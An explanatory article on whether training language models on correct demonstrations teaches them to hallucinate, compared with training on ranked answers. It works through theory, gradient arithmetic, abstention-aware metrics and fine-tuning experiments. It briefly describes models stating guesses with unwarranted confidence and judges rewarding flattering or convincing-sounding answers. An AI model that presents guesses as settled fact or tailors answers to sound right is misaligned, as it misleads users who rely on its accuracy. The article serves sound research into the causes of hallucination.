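# Training language models on ranked answers versus correct demonstrations only: effects on hallucination

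## What are the two kinds of training, and what counts as a hallucination?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, and all of them sometimes state falsehoods as fluently as they state facts. Researchers call these false statements hallucinations. In 2023 some researchers began to argue that one standard way of making an assistant, training the model to imitate correct answers, teaches it to hallucinate. They argued that another standard method, training the model on rankings of its own answers, corrects this. Goldberg (2023) writes in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that "supervised training teaches the model to lie". Judging the argument requires knowing what each method does to a model and what researchers count as a hallucination.

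### What a model does before and after fine-tuning

Developers begin with pretraining. They run the model over an enormous body of text, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that did come next. No label marks any sentence as true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that the model gets only examples of fluent language and has to approximate their overall distribution.

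Pretraining works well for anything with a pattern, and large models rarely misspell a word or leave a bracket open. A person's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has seen it once or never can only produce a plausible date. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove a lower bound on hallucination for arbitrary facts like these. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur exactly once, the pretrained model should be expected to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. Some hallucination therefore exists before fine-tuning, and the dispute is about what fine-tuning adds or removes.

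Software samples an answer from the model one token at a time. Suppose a user asks about a *Star Wars* character, "What is the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo?" Suppose also, with invented numbers, that the model gives "Solo" a probability of 0.5 as the first token of the answer, "Rogue" 0.2 and "I" 0.2, with the remaining 0.1 spread over thousands of other tokens. The software draws one token at random, weighted by those probabilities. If it draws "Rogue", it adds that token to the text and the model computes new probabilities for the next one. "One" is now by far the most likely, because *Rogue One* is a different *Star Wars* film. A single unlucky draw can therefore lead to a wrong answer, while a second run on the same question may well produce "Solo".

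A model that has only been pretrained may not answer a question. Goldberg points out that it might instead continue with several more questions, or with the remark that this is an important question, since both follow questions in real text. Fine-tuning is further training that makes the behaviour the developers want more likely.

### The same question as a demonstration and as a ranking

The Han Solo question comes from a 2023 talk by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, reported by The Decoder. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a demonstration pairs the question with the single answer "Solo". Training raises the probability of that answer by the same next-token method used in pretraining. Because probabilities sum to one, the probabilities of the alternatives fall, including those of "Rogue" and the "I" of "I don't know". The demonstration doesn't distinguish bad alternatives from tolerable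 ones.

For a ranking, developers give the model the question without an answer and sample several. A judge, who may be a paid contractor or another model, then puts them in order. A constructed example:

1. "Solo."
2. "I think it was Solo, but I'm not certain."
3. "I don't know."
4. "Rogue One."

Another judge might rank the answers differently. Someone who has seen neither film and finds "I don't know" unhelpful could easily put "Rogue One" third or even first.

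This kind of preference ranking shows that "Solo" is better than the hedged version but not how much better, a weakness The Decoder also mentions in its account of the talk. The top-ranked answer is not necessarily correct, because one of the four samples would have come first even if all of them had been wrong. Lambert likewise notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer in preference data is often just the least incorrect one.

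Developers train on ranked answers in one of two ways. They can train a second model, the reward model, to score any answer, and then use a reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), to make high-scoring answers more probable. Or they can train the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO).

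### Ranking comes on top of imitation

Developers normally use both methods. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) did so in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, when they built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They began with SFT on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked sampled answers to prompts from a set of 33,000, and most of those answers came from the SFT models. The researchers trained a reward model on the rankings, then ran PPO on 31,000 prompts, starting from the SFT model. This order is also practical, because a model that responds to a question with more questions gives a judge little to rank.

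Most experiments on the subject therefore compare SFT alone with SFT plus ranking. The model trained with ranking gets the same SFT as the other, plus more training on more prompts. The ranking stage also differs from the SFT stage in who wrote the answers, whether worse answers are used in training, and what the judge rewards, though people often treat these differences as one.

Contractors, or sometimes a stronger model, write demonstrations, while the model being trained usually generates the answers to be ranked. This self-generated data is called "on-policy". Lambert notes that the term is used more loosely here than in standard reinforcement learning, and covers answers from the current family of models as well as the latest version.

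Demonstrations also give only positive feedback, whereas a ranking marks some answers as ones to make less probable. Goldberg uses an argument from learning theory to explain why this could matter. In this argument, a careless or hostile teacher who chooses all the examples can mislead a learner by leaving out the important ones. This is much harder to do if the learner can propose its own answers and the teacher must truthfully say when they are wrong.

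It is a large assumption that the replies are truthful, though, and whether they are depends on the judge. The Decoder quotes Schulman describing human feedback as rewarding "what's convincing, what sounds right". Labelers often lack the information to check a claim, and Lambert lists length and flattery among the features that can sway them. A judge who checks each answer against an encyclopedia instead rewards answers that match it, which may produce a different model.

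Researchers can separately vary whose answers the model trains on, whether it also learns from the worse answers, and what the judge rewards. Best-answer fine-tuning samples several answers from the model, trains it to imitate the best one, and discards the rest. DPO on pairs written by another model trains on that model's answers and uses both the better and the worse answer in each pair. In either procedure, the judge can favor truthful answers or appealing ones. If a model hallucinates less after training on ranked answers, any of these three factors could be the reason.

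### False, or merely unsupported

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Even a true statement can be unsupported. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a paragraph about the Han Solo film that does not name its director, and the summary says that Ron Howard directed it. He did, but the summary was supposed to contain only what is in the paragraph. This is a closed-domain hallucination. If a model is asked for the film's title without being given any source text and answers "Rogue One", that is an open-domain hallucination, because it misstates a fact that the model had to recall from training.

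Other papers classify hallucinations in similar but not identical ways. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) separates factuality errors, which conflict with facts about the world, from faithfulness errors, which conflict with the supplied text or instructions. Kalai and colleagues call hallucinations that contradict the prompt "intrinsic", such as when a model miscounts the Ds in "DEEPSEEK".

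A filter can catch closed-domain hallucinations in a summary by comparing it with its source and removing whatever the source does not support. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) therefore finds no clear statistical reason why such hallucinations must occur. When a model answers from memory, there is no source text to compare the answer with. Goldberg's argument about imitation concerns answers from memory, so a result on summaries is only indirect evidence for or against it.

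A model can give a false answer without guessing, by repeating a popular misconception that appeared many times in its training text. Graders can also mark a correct answer as false. For example, automatic marking that accepts only an exact match with "Solo: A Star Wars Story" would count "Solo" as an error.

### Two places to look for confidence

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which the forecast was 70%. A perfectly calibrated model can still be mostly wrong, for example if it has 30% confidence in every answer and gets 30% of them right. If it states all those answers without expressing doubt, it hallucinates most of the time.

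Researchers can measure a model's confidence from its token probabilities (0.5 for "Solo", above) or from its wording ("It's Solo" against "I think it was Solo"). The two can disagree, since the bare answer "Solo" reads the same whether its probability was 0.5 or 0.99. Researchers haven't settled which is the better guide. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites work that found stated confidence better calibrated and work that found token probabilities better on less common questions. It also shows that which one comes out better can change with the method of measurement, even when the answers stay the same. Agreement between the wording and the internal confidence is called "faithful calibration". *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) distinguishes it from ordinary calibration, which concerns whether the answer is right. A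 model with high internal confidence in "Rogue One" that gives that answer without hedging is perfectly faithful, whether or not the answer is right.

Fine-tuning changes these quantities, and not always in the same direction as truthfulness. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) measured the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to options A to D on a set of multiple-choice questions. The pretrained model's probabilities closely matched the share of correct answers, but the match was much worse after the later stages of training. Those stages also greatly improved GPT-4's results on TruthfulQA, a test made of questions with tempting wrong answers. This comparison between the pretrained and finished models cannot separate the effect of SFT from that of ranking. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the confidence models state in words is already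 too high, and that both instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback push it further towards certainty.

### Why an error rate needs an abstention rate beside it

A model can also abstain, by saying "I don't know" or otherwise declining to answer. Abstention makes hallucination rates easy to misread. For example, one model might answer all of 100 questions, 55 of them correctly. A second model with the same knowledge might decline 40 questions, mostly ones it would have got wrong. A third might also decline 40, but pick them at random.

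| Constructed model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as share of all questions | Wrong, as share of questions answered | Wrong, as share of all responses that were not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 55 | 45 | 0 | 45% | 45% | 100% |
| Declines 40, mostly well chosen | 45 | 15 | 40 | 15% | 25% | 27% |
| Declines 40 at random | 33 | 27 | 40 | 27% | 45% | 40% |

The well-chosen refusals prevent 30 wrong answers but also withhold 10 right ones, which many users would accept. The random refusals are no evidence of self-knowledge. The model is still wrong on 45% of the questions it attempts, but its error rate over all questions falls from 45% to 27%. A researcher who reported only that figure could claim a 40% reduction in hallucinations, and by the same measure a model that declined all 100 questions would have an error rate of 0%.

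The last column has a precedent in published research. In *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) define the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not fully correct, including partly correct ones. They also report an index that subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, and they acknowledge that a model that refused every question would score 0 on it. That score would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested.

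Real models differ on abstention about as much as the invented ones. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes a test of factual recall that sorts answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted. OpenAI reports that its o4-mini model got 24% of the questions right and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini 22%, so the older model looks slightly better on accuracy alone. But o4-mini declined 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 26% wrong. *KGHaluBench* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave answers that matched the reference descriptions 38.80% of the time, but their hallucination rates were 30.00% and 58.67%, a gap due entirely to abstention.

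Even among the newest systems, a model with a low hallucination rate may often decline to answer. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 revision of the benchmark, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but it is not in the top three for right answers minus wrong ones, where the third-place score is 46. Both results are possible only if about half or more of its responses were refusals or partial answers.

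## Why might training on correct answers alone teach a model to make things up?

Fine-tuning can make a model more willing to guess even when every demonstration is true. The argument is that the people who wrote the demonstrations knew things the model doesn't, and their confident answers look the same whether or not the model could have produced them from its own pretraining.

### Copying someone who knows more

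Suppose a demonstrator answers 95 out of 100 questions and says "I don't know" to the other 5, while the model knows the answers to only 40. If SFT succeeds completely, the model will also answer 95 out of 100 new questions of the same kind. At most 40 of those answers can be based on knowledge, so at least 55 are guesses.

That minimum assumes that all five abstentions fall on questions the model doesn't know. If they fall at random, the model answers 38 of the 40 questions it knows and guesses at 57 of the other 60. On yes-or-no questions, about half of its guesses will be right, and on birthdays, about one in 365. A model that answered only what it knew would say "I don't know" 60 times, twelve times as often as the demonstrator, so it would imitate the demonstrator badly.

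The model can also know more than the demonstrator. If the demonstrator answers 70 questions and the model knows the answers to 90, a model that copies the demonstrator faithfully will withhold at least 20 answers it could have given, but copying won't make it state falsehoods.

Researchers who train robots and game-playing programs by imitation have proved a general form of this. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, consider a teacher that acts on information the student cannot see. They train the student with cross-entropy, the same kind of loss that SFT uses, and show that the best possible imitator learns an average:

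$$\pi_{\text{student}}(o)=\mathbb{E}\left[\pi_{\text{teacher}}(S)\mid f(S)=o\right]$$

Here π is a policy, meaning a rule that gives each action a probability. *S* is the full situation, and *f* removes whatever is hidden from the student, which leaves *o*. The student therefore takes each action as often as the teacher would, averaged over all the situations that look identical to the student. (The proof assumes that the student can represent any policy that depends only on *o*.)

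Their example of the damage is a game with doors. In a four-door version, three doors are unlocked. Each round, one of these is newly chosen to hide a reward of 2, and the other two hide a penalty of 2. The fourth door has a code lock and pays 1 for entering the code. The teacher knows where the reward of 2 is and always opens that door. A student that imitates the teacher opens an unlocked door at random and loses two thirds of a point per round on average. It would do better with the locked door, but the teacher never used it. For a language model, saying "I don't know" is like choosing the locked door, a safe option with a modest reward that a well-informed demonstrator rarely needs.

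A student that imitates a teacher can also fail to learn how to find things out. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) describes a game in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors and the player may listen before choosing. The teacher already knows where the tiger is, so it never listens, and the student never learns to. For a chat assistant, the equivalent of listening would be asking the user a question or looking something up.

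### What happens after the guess

Averaging explains why the model guesses, but not why it writes the rest of the reply as if the guess were settled. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with a very small example in *Shaking the foundations*. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert is told which box has the prize and always opens that one, and a model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results.

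The model works perfectly when it is used only to predict the expert. It gives each box a probability of one half, and once the expert has opened box 1, it correctly predicts that the prize is there. If the model now chooses a box itself, with no information about where the prize is, it picks one at random. But it still calculates probabilities as if the expert had made the choice, so after picking box 1 it predicts with certainty that the prize is there, when the correct probability is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. They also show that sampling from the averaged policy is mathematically the same as drawing a hidden fact at random and then acting as the expert would if that fact were true.

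In the Han Solo case, a model that has generated "Rogue One" continues as though someone who knew the answer had written it. It may add the director and release year, both accurate for *Rogue One*, which make the wrong answer more convincing.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (*Limitations of Agents* (2024)) measures the mismatch as delusion, which it defines as the KL divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between a policy that uses the hidden information and one that averages over it. For the two boxes, the delusion is one bit, the information in a single coin toss. The paper also gives a reason to imitate first anyway. A model can learn the rules of a game or the grammar of a language from the flawed data, which takes a great many examples, and a small amount of retraining on the right distribution can then remove the delusion.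 Weihs and colleagues are less optimistic about their doors, where a student that begins with imitation has to unlearn its habit and then find the code by chance.

Imitation isn't always harmful. *RAIL* (2026), a paper on training robots from better-informed teachers, gives a sufficient condition for copying a teacher perfectly: given what the student knows, the teacher's extra information doesn't change what the teacher does. Summarizing a supplied paragraph comes close to meeting this condition because the demonstrator and the model both have the paragraph, but answering from memory often doesn't.

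The analogy between robots and language models is imperfect, though. A model can learn the title of the Han Solo film because it stays the same, but the winning door changes in every round, so learning where it was last time doesn't help.

### Schulman's and Goldberg's versions

In a 2023 talk, Schulman applied the argument to chat assistants. According to The Decoder, he described the pretrained model as containing a kind of knowledge graph, a network of facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that turns those facts into answers. If the graph already contains the genre of *Star Wars*, a demonstration that gives it as "Sci-Fi" teaches the model to answer correctly without adding knowledge. But a demonstration with the answer "Solo" teaches the model to answer without knowing if that fact is missing from the graph.

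Schulman applied this argument to Alpaca, a recipe for training a small model on the output of a larger one. The setup is the same as in the 95-and-40 example, except that the demonstrator is a machine. He expected the small model to hallucinate more often because it would pick up ChatGPT's readiness to answer but have fewer facts in its graph.

Goldberg spells out the argument for questions that a model must answer from memory. If the model knows the demonstrated answer, SFT strengthens the link between question and answer, and ideally also the internal steps that led there. If the model doesn't know the answer, SFT still pushes the model to link the two. The model may then memorize that one pair, which Goldberg considers harmless but not very useful, since fine-tuning is meant to improve answers to other questions. Or it may generalize from the example and learn to make things up.

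People who write demonstrations can't avoid the second case by being careful, because they don't know what the model knows. Copying a stronger model doesn't avoid it either. Goldberg adds that the model being trained may learn to decline questions it could have answered but the stronger model could not.

He says that this argument "provably holds", but his essay doesn't contain a proof. The averaging result of Weihs and colleagues is the closest thing to one, but it applies to an ideal imitator, so it can't show whether a real network trained on thousands of examples memorizes or generalizes.

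### What one demonstration does to the probabilities

The arithmetic of a single training step shows where the harm could and could not come from. A language model gives each option a raw score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. For a question *x* and a demonstrated answer *y*\*, the SFT loss is

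$$L=-\log p(y^*\mid x)$$

For an answer of several tokens, this is the sum of the same quantity over the tokens. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) begins its analysis with the simplest case, a single token, and the same simplification helps here: treat the whole answer as one choice. Writing the loss in terms of the logits *z* gives −*z*\* + log Σ exp(*z*ⱼ), where *z*\* is the logit of the demonstrated answer. Its derivative is

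$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}=p_i-t_i$$

where the target *t* is 1 for the demonstrated answer and 0 for every other. The gradient is probability minus target, and training moves each logit in the opposite direction.

Suppose a model gives "Solo" a 10% chance. The table shows one deliberately large step, with a learning rate of 1 applied directly to the logits.

| Answer | Probability before | Target | Gradient on the logit | Probability after |
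|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Solo" | 0.10 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.27 |
| "Rogue One" | 0.40 | 0 | +0.40 | 0.30 |
| Other titles | 0.30 | 0 | +0.30 | 0.25 |
| "I don't know" | 0.20 | 0 | +0.20 | 0.18 |

On this question, the SFT step reduces the combined probability of a wrong title from 0.70 to about 0.55. It lowers the logit of every wrong title, with the largest drop for the most likely one.

SFT also lowers the logit of "I don't know", because that wasn't the demonstrated answer either. It pushes down each undemonstrated option in proportion to the probability the model already gave it. Had the model begun with 0.40 on "I don't know" and 0.20 on "Rogue One", SFT would have pushed the honest reply down twice as hard as the false one. If the other titles include "Solo: A Star Wars Story", its logit falls too, because the loss doesn't distinguish a false answer from a correct one in different words.

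### Does SFT reward guessing?

During SFT, the model doesn't produce answers that could be rewarded, so SFT doesn't literally reward it for guessing. The word "reward" fits reinforcement learning better, because there a lucky guess can earn a high score. If the SFT demonstrations are correct, every update raises the logit of a true answer and lowers the logits of all the false ones for the question being trained. An unlikely false answer can still gain a little probability for a while when a likelier one loses a lot, but the gain disappears as the demonstrated answer approaches certainty. A commenter called saetlan asked Goldberg why the model would learn a lie if the supervision supplies the true answer.

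Any lasting harm from correct demonstrations must therefore come through generalization, from the questions in the training set to questions outside it. The loss itself suggests how. The probability of "Solo" is the probability of giving some title at all (0.80) times the probability of "Solo" among the titles (0.125). Taking logarithms splits the loss in two:

$$-\log 0.10 = -\log 0.80-\log 0.125$$

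or 2.30 = 0.22 + 2.08. The model can reduce the larger part only by learning about this film, and that knowledge is useless for a question about someone's birthday. It can reduce the smaller part by becoming readier to answer, and this carries over to every question. Over thousands of demonstrations, the facts stay separate while the pushes towards answering add up.

Suppose that the demonstrator in the constructed case answers 95% of the questions whose answers the model hasn't learned. A model that attempts only 10% of these questions has an average loss of 2.19 on the choice between answering and abstaining. A model that attempts 95% has a loss of 0.20, the lowest possible. Training on the demonstrations therefore favors the second model, even though it hasn't learned any of the answers.

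This account assumes that the pretrained model has some internal signal that separates what it knows from what it doesn't, and that fine-tuning weakens the link between that signal and the decision to answer. Schulman thought that such a signal exists at least for simple questions. Without one, the model could not abstain selectively even before SFT, so SFT could not weaken that ability.

### Perhaps fine-tuning just teaches the fact

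The best objection to the argument came from KastanDay, a commenter on Goldberg's essay. KastanDay read Schulman as describing small-scale fine-tuning that changes only the last few layers of the network and leaves the stored facts as they were. If training updates all the weights, KastanDay argued, it updates the knowledge graph too, so fine-tuning is essentially more pretraining, and nobody says that pretraining teaches a model to lie. Another commenter, rama100, agreed that a demonstration makes "Solo" more likely next time, as intended, and doubted that changing only the last layers would leave the knowledge untouched.

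The objection is right about the trained question, as the table shows. A model that has learned the title is no longer guessing when it gives that title. Schulman describes a fixed store of facts with a separate function on top, which is too simple if training can alter both.

Training on a correct answer helps less with the questions users will ask later. Teaching the model one film title doesn't teach it any others, but the same update may make it slightly more willing to answer every question. A single step of full fine-tuning can therefore add a fact and also strengthen the habit of answering without knowing. How much it does of each has to be tested by experiment, because it depends on how quickly the network absorbs new facts, how often training repeats them, and how strongly the habit spreads to other questions. Kalai and colleagues cite an experiment by Gekhman and colleagues in which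 fine-tuning on new information first lowered hallucination rates and later raised them.

The comparison with pretraining is also less reassuring than it sounds, because pretraining produces falsehoods from true text too.

### Errors from error-free data

Kalai and colleagues prove this by comparing generating with judging. They imagine a test in which half of the statements are valid ones drawn from the training distribution and half are errors picked uniformly at random from all the plausible errors. The question about each statement is whether it is valid. Any language model can take this test if we count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible errors. In the simplest case, without prompts, the result is

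$$\text{err}\;\geq\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

The left side is the probability that the model generates an error. On the right, err with the subscript "iiv" (for "is it valid") is the share of the test the model gets wrong, |*V*| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures one kind of miscalibration. When the model responds to prompts, the fraction becomes the largest number of valid replies to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong ones.

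The proof covers two ways to fail the test. The first is a false statement that scores above the threshold. The model generates this statement with a probability of more than 1/|*E*|, which is more than twice the statement's share of the test, and this gives the factor of 2. The second is a true statement that scores below the threshold. Suppose that such statements make up 30% of the training text. A calibrated model also generates low-scoring statements about 30% of the time. But the true ones among them have tiny probabilities by definition, so nearly all of that 30% must be false statements.

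A question about one person's birthday has two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so the fraction is only about 0.005. If the date never appeared in training, the model can't distinguish it from the other 364 and can do no better than chance on the test. For questions like this that the training text always answers with a date, the bound implies an error rate of at least about 99%, minus δ. The test can also be hard for reasons other than missing facts. An older type of model that predicts each word from only the previous two can't tell whether "completely out of" should end in "her mind" or "his mind", because the "she" or "he" is too far back. It must err at least half the time on such a pair.

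A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors. The inequality allows for this through δ, the difference between the probability the model gives to the high-scoring statements and their share of the training distribution. Cross-entropy training keeps δ small, because while a gap remained, rescaling those probabilities would reduce the loss. The model that always abstains has a large δ and fits the training text badly. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, meaning models with no training beyond pretraining.

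The theorem shows that correct training data don't guarantee correct output. The version with prompts fits demonstrations well, since its training examples are questions paired with valid replies. But the theorem doesn't compare a model before and after SFT, so it can't show that SFT makes hallucination worse.

One construction in the proof closely resembles the 95-and-40 example. To show that the bound is nearly tight for arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues describe a learner that memorizes every answer it has seen. On unseen questions, it abstains at the same rate as in the training distribution and otherwise picks an answer uniformly at random. If half of all birthday questions in the training data are answered with a date, this learner gives a false date for about 50% of the birthdays it hasn't seen, and the figure rises to about 95% if 95% are answered. So if the person writing the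 demonstrations abstains less often than the writers of the pretraining text did, imitation produces more false answers even when every demonstration is correct.

This learner is perfectly calibrated by the measure in the theorem. It gives each date a probability of about 0.25%, so anyone who could inspect its token probabilities would know that it was guessing. Its answers sound sure only because it copied their wording from people who knew the dates.

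In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked pretrained models and their fully trained versions 22,267 factual questions, and counted wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. The pretrained Llama-3.1-8B gave 38 such answers and its fully trained version gave 596. Across five pairs of models, the count rose by a factor of 10 to 35. Part of the rise came from the chat format of the prompts, but in a separate comparison of three pairs, fully trained models given the same prompts as the pretrained ones, without the chat format, still made 4 to 14 times as many such errors.

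These models were close to certain of a single wrong answer. Averaging over what a demonstrator might have known would instead produce confident wording with low token probabilities. Huang and colleagues attribute the change to both stages of training, with SFT narrowing the spread of probabilities and preference training then widening the lead of the top answer, even when that answer is wrong.

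## Do experiments show that demonstrations cause hallucination?

Researchers test the argument against imitation by fine-tuning copies of one model on demonstrations that are all true. They vary how many of the demonstrated facts the model already knew, then give every copy the same new questions. Three groups published experiments like this in 2024 on models that are now old, and others have since run them on newer models.

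### Learning facts the model didn't know

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model with no training beyond pretraining. They first measured the model's knowledge so that they could then vary it. They put each question to the model ten times, each time after a different set of four solved examples, and recorded its top answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, for a total of 170 answers. If none was right, they classed the fact as unknown. For example, when asked "Where is Benedict located?", the model gave answers such as Louisiana and Texas but never Hubbard County. They classed a fact as highly known if the top answer was right all ten times, maybe known if it was right some of the time, and weakly known if only the random samples contained the right answer. By this measure, 36% of the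 facts in the question set were unknown.

They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and trained a model on each for up to 50 epochs (passes through the training set). None of the test questions appeared in these sets, so the model could answer them only from what it had learned in pretraining.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. After 5 to 10 epochs, when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, it could reproduce most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. Gekhman and colleagues found that if training stopped there, removing the unknown facts from the training set barely changed test accuracy. The unknown facts lowered accuracy later, as the model went on to learn them. The table shows what happened when all the training facts came from one class.

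| Training facts | All test questions, best stopping point | All test questions, 50 epochs | Highly known questions, best stopping point | Highly known questions, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After 50 epochs of fine-tuning on only unknown facts, the model got 44% of the highly known questions wrong, although it had answered all of them correctly before.

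Gekhman and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the results from all their mixtures and epochs:

$$\text{accuracy}\approx 36.9+7.3\,k-8.3\,u$$

Here *k* is the number of known training facts the model has learned to reproduce, divided by the size of the training set, and *u* is the same for unknown facts. For a training set that is half known and half unknown, the line predicts 40.6% accuracy when the model has learned only the known half and 36.4% when it has learned both halves. In the real run, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%, so both predictions are 2.4 points too low, but the predicted fall of 4.2 points is correct.

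The damage also extended to seven kinds of question that never appeared in training, where the two coefficients were +3.2 and −3.0. Learning the locations of unfamiliar places can therefore make a model worse at answering questions about who founded something.

The model answered every question in these runs, so each wrong answer counts as a hallucination. But on the highly known questions, the model failed to state facts it could state before, whereas Schulman and Goldberg had predicted that it would guess instead of abstaining.

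### What a model says when it doesn't know

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, came closer to testing that prediction. They reasoned that a model can lower its loss on unfamiliar demonstrations just by learning which answers such questions tend to have, and giving those whatever the question is. The best "blind guess" of this sort is

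$$P_{\text{unf}}=\arg\min_{P}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}}L(P,s_i)$$

where *L* is the training loss, *s*ᵢ is the target for example *i*, and *P* is one distribution over answers that has to serve for every unfamiliar example. In SFT it works out as the frequency of each answer among the unfamiliar demonstrations. This is the averaging that Weihs and colleagues proved for imitators in general, confined to the questions where the model has nothing better to go on.

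To test the idea, researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with options A to D. In one training set, the answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters, and in another they were half B and half C. On familiar test questions, both models favored the correct letter. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved towards equal probabilities for all four letters and the second's towards an even split between B and C, regardless of the correct answer.

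They then used TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions with short answers, to test the effect of changing the answers in unfamiliar demonstrations. A model trained on the true answers gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. A second model, trained with "I don't know" in place of the true answer on unfamiliar questions, answered "I don't know" more often instead. A third model, the control, was trained with "I don't know" just as often, but on randomly chosen questions, and how often it abstained didn't depend on how familiar a question was.

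So the second model had connected the phrase to something inside the network that differs between familiar and unfamiliar questions, rather than merely picking up the phrase. This is good evidence that such a signal exists, which the argument against imitation depends on. It is also evidence that training on correct demonstrations for unfamiliar questions connects the signal to guessing.

Negative feedback alone doesn't remove the problem. Kang and colleagues repeated the MMLU test with PPO, adding a fifth option for abstaining. They trained two models, giving both +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a blind guess among the four letters earned −1.75 on average. The model that also got −3 for abstaining guessed on unfamiliar questions, while the model that got 0 for abstaining learned to abstain on them.

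Reward models guess in the same way when an answer is unfamiliar. If the unfamiliar answers in a reward model's training data are all correct, it learns to score any unfamiliar answer as correct. Kang and colleagues saw this effect when they used reinforcement learning to improve Llama 2's short biographies. After SFT, 47% of the facts in the biographies were true. Reinforcement learning raised this to 53% with a reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers, and to 64% with one trained on Llama 2's own answers. On summaries of film and book plots, the three figures were 45%, 54% and 80%. Llama 2's answers about unfamiliar subjects are mostly wrong, so the second reward model had learned to give unfamiliar claims a low score.

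### Obscure facts from the pretraining text

Fine-tuning can do harm even when the model has already seen the facts it is fine-tuned on. In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) first trained a small model on invented facts, showing it all of them but some far more often than others. Fine-tuning it on the most frequent facts gave about 10% better accuracy on new questions than fine-tuning it on the rarest. The gap persisted even when the model could already recite all the facts in the pretraining format.

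They then ran a matched test on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Both training sets asked about countries, sports and occupations, and the answers in both were always USA, soccer or actor. One set asked about well-known subjects such as Chrysler, and the other about obscure ones such as the actor Edwin Wallock. On test questions with other answers, the model trained on well-known subjects scored 44.5% and the model trained on obscure ones scored 37.4%. Even training on obscure subjects was a large improvement on the original model, which scored 20.1% without fine-tuning, presumably because it was unused to the format.

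Ghosal and colleagues attribute the gap to a shortcut. Instead of looking up the name to answer "What is Edwin Wallock's occupation?", a model can ignore it and give a common occupation. For a network with one layer, they prove that the choice depends on how strongly the model has stored the fact. If the name points to the correct answer more strongly than the question's wording does, a training step increases the attention (the weight the network gives to each part of the text) on names. Otherwise, the step reduces attention to names in every question with that wording. The real Llama model paid less attention to names after training on obscure subjects, as the proof suggests.

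On history questions from MMLU, the Llama model scored 58.8% after fine-tuning on the whole training set, 61.4% after fine-tuning on the better-known half and 55.6% after fine-tuning on the lesser-known half. Training on the better-known half alone gave a higher score than training on the whole set, even though the answers left out were all correct.

### Do newer models behave in the same way?

Experiments mostly show that they do. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on equal numbers of highly known and unknown facts. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 93% accuracy on new questions about highly known facts within two epochs, then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown facts. When trained on known facts alone, it finished at 96%. The two larger models, with 7 and 8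 billion parameters, finished 11 to 12 points lower with the unknown facts than without them. Accuracy fell more, by 18 to 21 points, on facts that the models had known less firmly.

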